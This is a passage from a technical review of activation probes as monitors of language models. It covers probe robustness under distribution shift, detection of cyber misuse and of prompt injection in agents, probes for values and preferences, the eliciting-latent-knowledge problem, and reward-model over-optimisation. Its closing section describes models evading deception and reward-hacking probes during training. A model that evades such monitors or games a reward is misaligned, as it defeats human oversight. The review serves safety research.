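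The team compared the polynomial probe with linear and MLP probes that used the same layer, averaging and training data. The data came from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. They scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). Averaged across four language models, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.3 points on held-out training data and by 0.9 on WildGuardMix's separate test set. The MLP probe's lead over the linear probe shrank from 1.3 points to 0.5. All the probes scored roughly 10 points lower on the test set, so it probably differs noticeably from the training data.

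Oldfield and colleagues also applied the probes for Gemma 3 27B to other datasets without retraining. The figures below are percentages:

| Probe | ToxicChat: harmful caught | ToxicChat: harmless flagged | OpenAI-Moderation: harmful caught | OpenAI-Moderation: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78.7 | 12.5 | 85.4 | 32.6 |
| MLP | 82.8 | 10.1 | 89.7 | 34.5 |
| Polynomial | 82.2 | 8.0 | 90.0 | 32.0 |

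On both datasets, the polynomial probe caught more harmful prompts than the linear probe and raised fewer false alarms, so a different threshold can't explain its lead. This is good evidence that non-linearity can help under shift, though it comes from one layer of one model. The datasets also use different definitions of "harmful". For example, ToxicChat labels a request for a love story in which the girl dies as harmless, but the probes flagged it.

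The amount of training data may explain why non-linearity helped here but not in ProbeDrift. The polynomial probe needs more examples because it has about 1.4 million parameters, while the linear probe has 5,377. The probes here were trained on about 69,000 examples, compared with 1,800 in ProbeDrift. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, where they expect both kinds of non-linear probe to need stronger regularisation. But data alone is not enough, since the MLP probe in the typo experiment was trained on even more examples and non-linearity did not help.

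On some tasks, a linear probe leaves little room for improvement. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied AI agents that read emails and web pages in which an attacker may have hidden instructions. They trained linear probes to detect whether the latest material contained such an attack. They used eight combinations of attack, environment and agent instructions for training, and 16 combinations in which all three were new for testing. Across eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979.

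These scores are slightly optimistic, because Dong and colleagues chose the layer for each model by its score on the same test data. They report that other probe architectures also performed well on unseen settings. Linear probes trained on one benchmark transferred to two others, with an AUROC of 0.965 for Qwen3-8B. Here, the direction that the probe learned seems to stay useful when the attack and its surroundings change, which is when a linear probe should work.

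### Which tokens the probe reads

Much larger gaps appear when probes have to find a short passage in a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyber misuse on 3,175 examples, none of them long prompts. They tested the probes on prompts that were typically hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in which a request for help with an attack came before, after or in the middle of ordinary code. They chose every threshold on separate validation data. The last column below is their weighted average of the error rates on all test sets, with false alarms on everyday prompts weighted most heavily.

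| Probe | Long-prompt attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention within short windows (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Highest token for each of 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |

Averaging fails because the code dilutes the request's score. If the 500 tokens of a request score 4 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.997, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe can give the request more weight, but its weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so a very large number of tokens with small weights can still outweigh it. The selected probe avoids this by computing an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and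 taking the highest average.

The linear probe in the second row shows how much of the improvement comes from combining the tokens differently. It has the same weights as the probe in the first row but uses the highest value of a moving average along the text. It missed even fewer attacks than the selected probe but raised far more false alarms, flagging 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe's non-linear layers may have made it more precise, but it was also trained with the windows, whereas the linear probe was trained with plain averages.

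Non-linear probes can also do much worse than linear ones. The probe in the last row passes every token through an MLP and takes the highest score for each of its 20 heads, so a single misleading token can cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

The linear baseline may be weaker than it needs to be. In a separate test on public datasets without distribution shift, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, about 0.13 below an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. An attention probe beat the logistic regression by only about 0.03.

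The random starting weights also made a large difference. Among 100 attention probes with the same design and training data, the median weighted error was 3.8% and the lowest was 1.8%. Selecting a probe on validation data did not find the best one, and the selected probe had an error of 3.5%. The averaging linear probe varied much less, with a median of 6.4% and a lowest error of 6.1%. But the linear probe with the moving average had a median of 8.4% and a lowest error of 4.7%, so taking a maximum over tokens makes a probe sensitive to its starting weights even without hidden layers.

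Averaging across tokens works well when the evidence is spread throughout a text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They compared six ways of combining tokens in layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, all of which read each token linearly. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, and the test texts came from six other datasets, including medical conversations and records. Averaging did nearly as well as the two probes that learned to weight tokens, while reading only the last token consistently did poorly.

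The mean AUROC on these unfamiliar datasets was above 0.91, according to the abstract of the team's workshop talk. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using such a probe as a first filter rather than as the only monitor.

Using more tokens makes a probe more robust to some kinds of damage and less robust to others. In the typo experiment, probes that used the whole message lost at most 0.5 points when the typos were concentrated near the end. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, the attention probe lost 3.8 points, the linear probe on the final token lost 6.9, and an MLP probe that averaged its scores over all tokens lost 16.8. They attribute the MLP probe's loss to uniform averaging, which gives damaged tokens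 the same weight as intact ones, but a linear probe that averaged over the last 16 tokens lost only 4.5 points. They did not test a linear probe that averaged over the whole message, so the MLP itself may also have contributed to the loss.

### How ReLU networks extrapolate

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Keyulu Xu and colleagues studied how ReLU MLPs behave far from their training data. Moving from any activation $x$ in a fixed direction $v$ gives the input $x + tv$. In a network with one hidden layer, the input to each hidden unit changes linearly with $t$ and crosses zero at most once. After the last crossing, every unit is either off or changing at a constant rate, so the output also changes linearly with $t$. The output of a probe with 256 hidden units can therefore bend at most 256 times along this line, however curved the concept's true boundary is.

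When a wide network with one hidden layer is trained in a mathematically simplified regime, its output provably approaches a straight line quickly as the input moves away from the origin. Such networks also provably extrapolate a linear rule correctly if the training data covers every direction. If some directions are missing, the network may continue with the wrong slope in those directions.

The two-unit probe for the product of $a$ and $b$ computes $|a+b| - 1$, which equals $ab$ when each feature is 1 or −1. But at $a = 3$ and $b = -0.2$, the product is −0.6 and the probe's score is 1.8, which has the wrong sign. A quadratic probe that computes $ab$ itself would be right. The two probes give identical scores on the original four cases, so success on new data depends on whether the probe's form happens to match the concept. High-degree polynomials carry a further risk because doubling an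 activation multiplies a fifth-power term by 32.

A linear probe has the same slope everywhere, which is correct only if the concept keeps its direction. An MLP probe's slope varies between regions, and only a few training examples may have determined it in any given region. The theory therefore doesn't favour either kind of probe in general.

New activations of ordinary size can still vary in directions that the training data does not cover. The 1,800 averaged activations in a ProbeDrift training set span at most 1,800 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. Plain gradient descent changes a probe's first-layer weights only along the directions that the training activations span. A linear probe that starts from zero therefore gives no weight to the remaining directions. An MLP has to start from random weights, which keep their random values in the remaining directions unless a penalty shrinks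 them. If new data varies along these directions, the MLP's score changes arbitrarily. This could be one reason different seeds give such different results under shift, although the argument does not hold exactly for optimisers such as Adam.

### Remedies

The most direct evidence is for training on varied data. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to an attention probe's training data, the share of long-prompt attacks it missed fell from 87.88% to 1.34%. However, training took 22 times as much compute, and the probe they selected had nearly the same overall error without training on any long prompts. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved their probes, and that keeping the synthetic data in the training set still helped when they had 256 such examples.

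Adding more data from the same sources helps less reliably. In ProbeDrift, quadrupling the examples raised the MLP's score on Llama from 0.36 to 0.40 on the mixture of other datasets. On a different task, the score fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice the data, then rose to 0.32 with four times as much. Training on varied data also has limits. When David and colleagues left each of their 29 datasets out of training in turn, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe.

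Better labels can matter too. On medical questions with long answers, Stacey and colleagues replaced their usual correctness scores with GPT-5's judgements in both training and testing, and the PRR on a different task rose from 0.19 to 0.46. The new test labels may account for part of this increase, since the same probe scored only 0.13 against the old ones.

Middle layers and averaging over the answer's tokens are sensible defaults for predicting correctness, but neither works everywhere. In ProbeDrift, later layers were better for Qwen-2.5-3B. Dong and colleagues found their strongest signal in layer 2 of 32 in one model and in late layers of several others. Averaging is close to the worst choice for detecting a short request inside a long document. The layer and the way of combining tokens therefore need testing on shifted data, because in-distribution scores barely distinguish the options.

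A probe can also read from a more stable position. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, read the activation at its end, and discarded the text before the model replied. Typos lowered the score of a linear probe trained at this position by only 0.6 points, compared with 12.0 for the original probe. Training the original probe on messages with random typos reduced its drop to 3.7 points.

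The added text also raised the linear probe's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%. Without the added text, an attention probe reached 81.0% and a probe based on the highest token scores reached 82.1%. Moving the linear probe to a better position therefore improved accuracy about as much as replacing it with a non-linear probe over the whole message.

Another approach restricts the probe to features that the model has been shown to use. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, under ten shifts such as typos, translation and rewording. It used interchange interventions with linear maps to locate the variables in each task's algorithm, such as whether the giver in a sentence about two friends is named first or second.

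A linear probe at these locations had an average AUROC of 0.78 across the ten shifts, compared with 0.71 for a linear probe on the prompt's last token. It did better under six shifts and about equally well under the other four, where the two probes may have used much the same activations. Both probes are linear and were trained on the same kind of labels, so the gain comes from the choice of locations.

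Huang and colleagues did better still without a trained classifier. They copied the variable's value from a new prompt into several prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the algorithm predicts. This method performed best under eight of the ten shifts. When they changed the language of the names in the mango task, the method scored 0.997, compared with 0.607 for the last-token probe. The method needs several extra runs of the model for each prompt and an algorithm that researchers have already identified. Writing down such an algorithm for a concept like harmful intent would be much harder.

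A language model can decide the cases where a probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, accepted the probe's answer when the score fell outside them, and sent every prompt in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of the prompts gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars overlap. But this method can correct only mistakes where the score falls between the thresholds. If a probe gives a long prompt containing an attack the same low score as harmless code, the prompt is never sent to the language model.

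Stacey and colleagues instead based the decision on how far an activation lies from the training data. Their method combines the MLP probe with the probability baseline for nearby activations, and uses the baseline alone once an activation is farther out than half of the training examples. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 in-distribution, 0.61 on the mixture of other datasets and 0.57 under the three larger shifts, where it matched the baseline. On long answers, where the baseline is at chance, it scored between −0.01 and 0.03 under every shift.

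## Can a model's representation of values be trusted?

A probe that could detect from a model's activations whether a plan is good would be very useful for overseeing AI systems. Researchers have trained several kinds of probe on labels related to values, but these labels may record a text's claims about right and wrong, what people would approve of, or what the model tends to choose. A probe can predict one of these accurately and still predict the others poorly.

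### Moral content, human approval and the model's own choices

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes to detect ten moral values, such as courage and equality. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 800 short passages, half of them relevant to the value, and scored every token's relevance from 0 to 6. Linear probes trained on these abstract passages also detected the values in stories and in explanations of decisions. But the relevance scores don't depend on whether a passage approves of the value, so "Courage is the highest virtue" and "Courage is a vice of fools" should both score high. Nothing in the probe's training indicates which is right.

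*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six linear probes for moral categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. The directions for moral dilemmas partly combined those of the conflicting categories, but most of their variance was specific to the conflict. The paper concludes that the model represents the tension itself, "not a pre-resolved judgment". A probe for a dilemma might therefore detect that care and loyalty conflict in a story without showing which should prevail.

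Even a component that changes a model's moral answers may have little to do with morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used prompts ending in "is morally" and found attention heads with this effect in all 14 models it studied. It points out that such a head could respond to moral content, to normative judgments of every kind (including those about etiquette or prudence), or simply to the word "morally".

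Labels for approval come from people's verdicts, and labels for the model's preferences come from its choices. The table shows how the three kinds of label can differ for tasks given to Google's Gemma-3-27B:

| Task | Moral content | Human approval | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competition maths problem | None | Neutral | Usually chosen |
| A request for help with bribery | Yes | Disapproval | Usually avoided |
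| The same request, when the model plays an evil character | Yes | Disapproval | Often chosen |

The two bribery rows differ only in the last column. If a probe gives both rows the same low score, that score may be correct as a measure of approval, but it is wrong as a measure of the model's preference in one of the rows.

A high correlation with one label guarantees surprisingly little about another. If a probe's score has a correlation of $r$ with the first label, and the two labels have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the score's correlation with the second label can lie anywhere in the range

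$$r\rho \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\rho^2)}.$$

With $r = 0.87$ and $\rho = 0.5$, that can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.86. The labels may also overlap less than hoped. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions in moral dilemmas in several languages with the values of the communities that speak those languages, and found only sparse and inconsistent associations.

### Preference probes in Gemma and Qwen

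Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied the model's own choices in Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly showed a model two tasks and let it pick one to complete. From these choices they fitted a number $\mu$, the task's utility, such that

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks differ by 1 in utility, the model picks the better-liked one 84% of the time. "Preference" here means this tendency to choose, and economists call it revealed preference.

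The team then trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict utilities from the activation at the end of a prompt containing a single task, and tested it on a separate 1,000. On new tasks, the correlation between prediction and utility was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the team left a whole topic, such as mathematics or fiction, out of training and tested on it, the correlation fell to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

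An earlier report of the work, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported 0.86 for Gemma and 0.82 on held-out topics. In 77% of cases, the probe correctly predicted which of two tasks the model would choose. A probe on a small sentence-embedding model, which represents only the text of the task, reached 0.35 on held-out topics, so the topic and wording explain only part of the result.

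#### Evaluative or descriptive?

Gemma prefers mathematics tasks, so a probe could predict its preferences partly by detecting mathematics. Gilg and colleagues call a direction descriptive if it encodes a property of the task, and evaluative if it encodes how favourable the task is to the model in its current context. To distinguish the two, they kept the task fixed and changed what the model preferred. The task's score along the direction should then change with the model's choices if the direction is evaluative, and stay the same if it is purely descriptive.

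With a prompt such as "you adore cheese", the model chose tasks about cheese more often and the probe scored them higher. Across the tasks that such prompts targeted, the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 in a harder test where the preferences conflicted, such as a maths problem about cheese for a model told to love cheese and find maths tedious. In another test, the team changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the task that matched the changed sentence had the largest shift in probe score out of 50 tasks.

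One test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic, and every request was followed by a response that fulfilled it. Under the default assistant, the Gemma probe scored harmful conversations 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, it scored them 1.15 points higher. With a probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, using the same utilities as labels, harmful conversations still scored lower in both cases, by 3.23 points under the default assistant and 1.01 points under the evil character.

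This is good evidence that the direction is more than a topic detector, but it doesn't fully exclude a descriptive explanation. The persona prompt is part of the text, and whether a task matches a character's stated tastes is a descriptive fact. The embedding probe also reversed its ranking of true and false statements when the prompt included an instruction to lie, so text alone can produce such a reversal. The harmful–harmless reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the difference shrank towards zero without changing sign.

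The team also used published versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose character comes from fine-tuning, which avoids the problem of the prompt. For all 11 characters, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted each character's preferences better than the ordinary model's utilities did.

#### Transfer between characters

Gilg and colleagues compared seven characters on Gemma: the default assistant and six that they created by prompting. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. If the assistant's probe had predicted only the assistant's own utilities, its correlation with the evil character's preferences should have been no higher than that, but it was 0.243. In all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another character, the probe's correlation with the other character's preferences was higher than the correlation between the two characters' utilities.

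Probes transfer between characters, but weakly. Among the six prompted characters, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the character being played, and 0.67 with those of the character it was trained on. Someone who used such a probe on an unfamiliar character would mostly be reading the training character's preferences. The earlier report used the same evil character and found a correlation of −0.16 instead of 0.243, so the result also depends on details of the set-up. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, training on four characters instead of one raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

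#### Steering

To test whether the direction affects choices, the team added it to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. On Gemma, at a strength of 6% of the activations' typical size, the chance that the model chose the task given the added direction rose to about 99%, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. Random directions had no effect. The earlier report had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, at half the strength and on pairs where the model had no firm preference. Gilg and colleagues chose the displayed range of strengths after looking at the results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an artefact of that choice.

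Adding the same direction throughout the text also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse harmless ones. On Qwen, the probe's correlation was higher, but the steering methods tested produced no comparable effect, so there is weaker evidence that Qwen uses the information the probe decodes.

#### What the preference probes leave open

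The utilities describe which of two tasks a model completes, not which states of the world it would bring about, let alone which ones are good for people. The direction also isn't unique, since several probes at right angles to one another predicted the same preferences on familiar data. The paper doesn't claim that the models have good or bad experiences.

The most worrying result for an overseer comes from a version of Qwen that the team fine-tuned to be a sadist. Probes trained and tested on the same version had correlations of 0.94 for the default assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 when applied to the sadist, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 when applied to the assistant. Both sets of preferences were linearly decodable, but a probe trained before the change was of no use after it. An overseer would most want a warning when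 training has changed a model's preferences, which is when an old probe may stop working. Probes transferred better between the Llama characters, and it is unclear whether the larger model, the kind of training or the character explains the difference.

### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why a probe trained on people's judgments, instead of the model's choices, may learn to predict the judgments and miss the facts behind them. In their example, an AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome is good.

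Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor can forecast the misleading video only by taking the tampering into account, so its internal state contains the information that the diamond is gone. The aim is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from that state. The reporter is a kind of probe, though it may be much larger than the ones described so far.

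People can supply reliable labels only for simple scenarios that they fully understand. Two very different reporters fit those labels:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own account of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether it lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

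In every training scenario, what a person would believe is also true, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They disagree when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, because the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe. Labelling errors favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 out of 1,000 scenarios in a predictable way, it matches all of the labels, while the direct translator matches 99%.

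This is a case of confounded labels, with the labeller's belief as the second property. The usual remedy is to add examples on which the two properties disagree, but people cannot label those examples correctly, so collecting more of their labels does not help. A non-linear probe doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because it can represent both reporters. Restricting the probe to a linear one may not help, even though simulating a person is complicated, because a model trained on human writing may already represent what people would believe, perhaps along a direction that a linear probe can read.

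One could instead try to favour the direct translator by some property other than its answers. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and answers accordingly. Its answers are hard to predict and depend on the internal state, but they carry no information about the tampering.

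Christiano and colleagues reason about the worst case. They claim only that nobody has ruled out that training would find the human simulator. They also chose the diamond because its location is a plain fact. People disagree about whether an outcome is good even when they know all the facts, so it is harder to say what a direct translator should report when asked about that.

### Do models already contain a concept of human values?

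*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a reason to hope that people's values are easier to find in a neural network than in a simulation that tracks every molecule of those people. The simulation would contain everything there is to know about their values, but we would still need a way to find the values in it. Similarly, a perfect decoder almost always exists, but training may not find it. Wentworth argues that a neural network has to summarise because it cannot track every molecule. A good summary keeps what matters for predicting distant things, and Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction.

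Trees, for example, are complicated, yet image networks often represent them with a single neuron or direction. Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict also end up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, a system trained on human feedback might use that existing concept because that is easier than learning a new one.

The feedback would have to be good enough to single out human values but too noisy to reveal how people produced it. With less noise, the system would score better by modelling the feedback process itself, as the human simulator does. Wentworth says that feedback meeting both conditions may not exist, and gives the approach a 10–20% chance of working even if the simple representation exists, or about 10% overall.

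Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long described value identification, the problem of specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, as a major difficulty. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that asking GPT-4 comes close to providing such a function. GPT-4 answers ethical questions about as sensibly as an average person, and anyone can read its answers.

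*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) adds evidence that models represent moral values before anyone teaches them to. The study used models trained only to predict text, and an algorithm that searches for labels that are mutually coherent according to the model. Without human labels, this method beat the chatbot versions of the models on two benchmarks of moral judgment. Models fine-tuned on the resulting labels did at least as well as models fine-tuned on human labels.

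The most common objection is that a model can know what people value without acting on it. Barnett accepts this and claims only that specifying human values has become easier, not that making a model act on them has. The objection matters less for a probe, because an overseer could use the model's knowledge of human values to judge plans even if the model doesn't act on that knowledge. The model's answers in conversation are less suitable for this because the model could lie, a problem that an accurate probe would avoid.

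A more damaging objection is that "human values" could mean what people would endorse after learning all the facts and thinking for a long time. GPT-4's answers and the two benchmarks match what people say about situations they can understand, which may be different, and high benchmark scores are no evidence of what people would endorse after that reflection. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgment, and that MIRI's earlier essays asked only for the judgments an ordinary person would make.

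Human-level judgment may be enough for a system that proposes ordinary plans, because people mostly judge such plans soundly. It is less likely to be enough for a system that searches millions of plans for the one with the highest score.

### Choosing plans with a probe

Good plans for a hard problem may be rare. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is good, and a probe approves 99% of good plans (its sensitivity) and 1% of bad ones (its false positive rate). If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, its AUROC is 0.9995. Out of a million plans, it approves 990 of the 1,000 good ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 bad ones, so the share of approved plans that are good is

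$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%.$$

| Plans | Good | Bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Approved by the probe | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Approved by two such probes with independent errors | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Approved by two such probes with identical errors | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Approved by one probe with a 10% false positive rate | 990 | 99,900 | 1% |

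Good plans are 90 times as common among the plans the probe approves as among all plans, yet about ten out of eleven approved plans are bad. For 90% of the approved plans to be good, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 9,000. Adding a second probe can achieve this if its errors are independent of the first probe's, but two probes trained on the same people's labels probably share many errors. The last row shows how much these results depend on the false positive rate staying the same on new plans.

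Picking the plan with the highest score requires a more reliable probe than approving every plan above a threshold, because it favours plans that the probe scores too highly. A held-out test draws its examples from a fixed source, so a rare overestimate barely affects the average, but a search for high scores selects for plans where the probe makes that error.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of this, with three possible outputs:

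| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If we draw two different outputs at random, the score ranks them correctly 92% of the time. If we instead draw $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest score, the average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four. With 100 draws it falls to 0.47, even though the score and its accuracy on random pairs are unchanged. The average falls because output 3 appears in 87% of these larger samples and has the highest score whenever it appears.

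### Reward models and over-optimisation

Reward models are the most widely used read-outs of values. To build one, developers replace a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then train the model on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that it learns to predict their approval. The new layer usually computes a weighted sum of the entries in the last activation, so it has the form of a linear probe, though training also changes the layers beneath it. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

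A reward model can be hard to understand even though its last layer has a simple form. *reward-lens* (2026) split the scores of two widely used reward models into each component's contribution along this layer's weight vector. The size of a component's contribution did not predict how much intervening on that component changed the score.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimises such a score. Human verdicts were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised the proxy score, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ answers, and checked the gold score.

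They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For the best of $n$ answers it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

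where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and take different values in the two formulas. In the first formula the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has vanished by $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it reaches 1 at $d = 2$ and returns to zero at $d = 4$. The team chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

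Random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score fell. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy would then be expected to score 1 point above average on the gold score. Optimisation would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score, but more of it would never make the answers worse. The proxy's errors must therefore have had some other structure, perhaps like output 3 in the example above.

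According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way. The problem therefore isn't specific to one training method.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They treat the true qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

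$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $m$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log m}$. If $p$ is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit by about 40%. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

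The test of this prediction used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The gold standard was again a model, whereas real human judgments may contain mistakes that all the labellers share, which more comparisons cannot correct.

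*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a very capable agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed score for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, this agent causes a catastrophe unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe in the same setting, because causing a disaster takes skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

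The theorem assumes that maximising an arbitrary objective usually leads to something much worse than doing nothing in particular. This is plausible for an agent that can change the world on a large scale, but much less plausible for a chatbot choosing among a thousand answers. The measured curves cover only cases like the chatbot's, so we can't use them to confirm or refute the theorem.

### Training a model against a probe

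Developers can use a probe's score as a training signal, for example by penalising a model whenever the probe detects deception. The model can lower the penalty by dropping the behaviour or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites one study in which penalising a probe's score reduced sycophancy, and another in which training with a lie detector produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the training details.

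In the small text classifier trained with a penalty on linear traces of "country", an MLP probe could still decode the concept when a linear probe could not. Non-linear probes can therefore detect some concepts that evade linear ones, as long as training does not also penalise what the non-linear probes can decode.

A model can also evade a probe by changing its output. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) first tried monitoring models with logistic regression on either the average activation or the last token's activation. These probes became easy to evade as the models' responses grew longer during reinforcement learning. The paper then switched to an attention probe, whose score depended less on response length.
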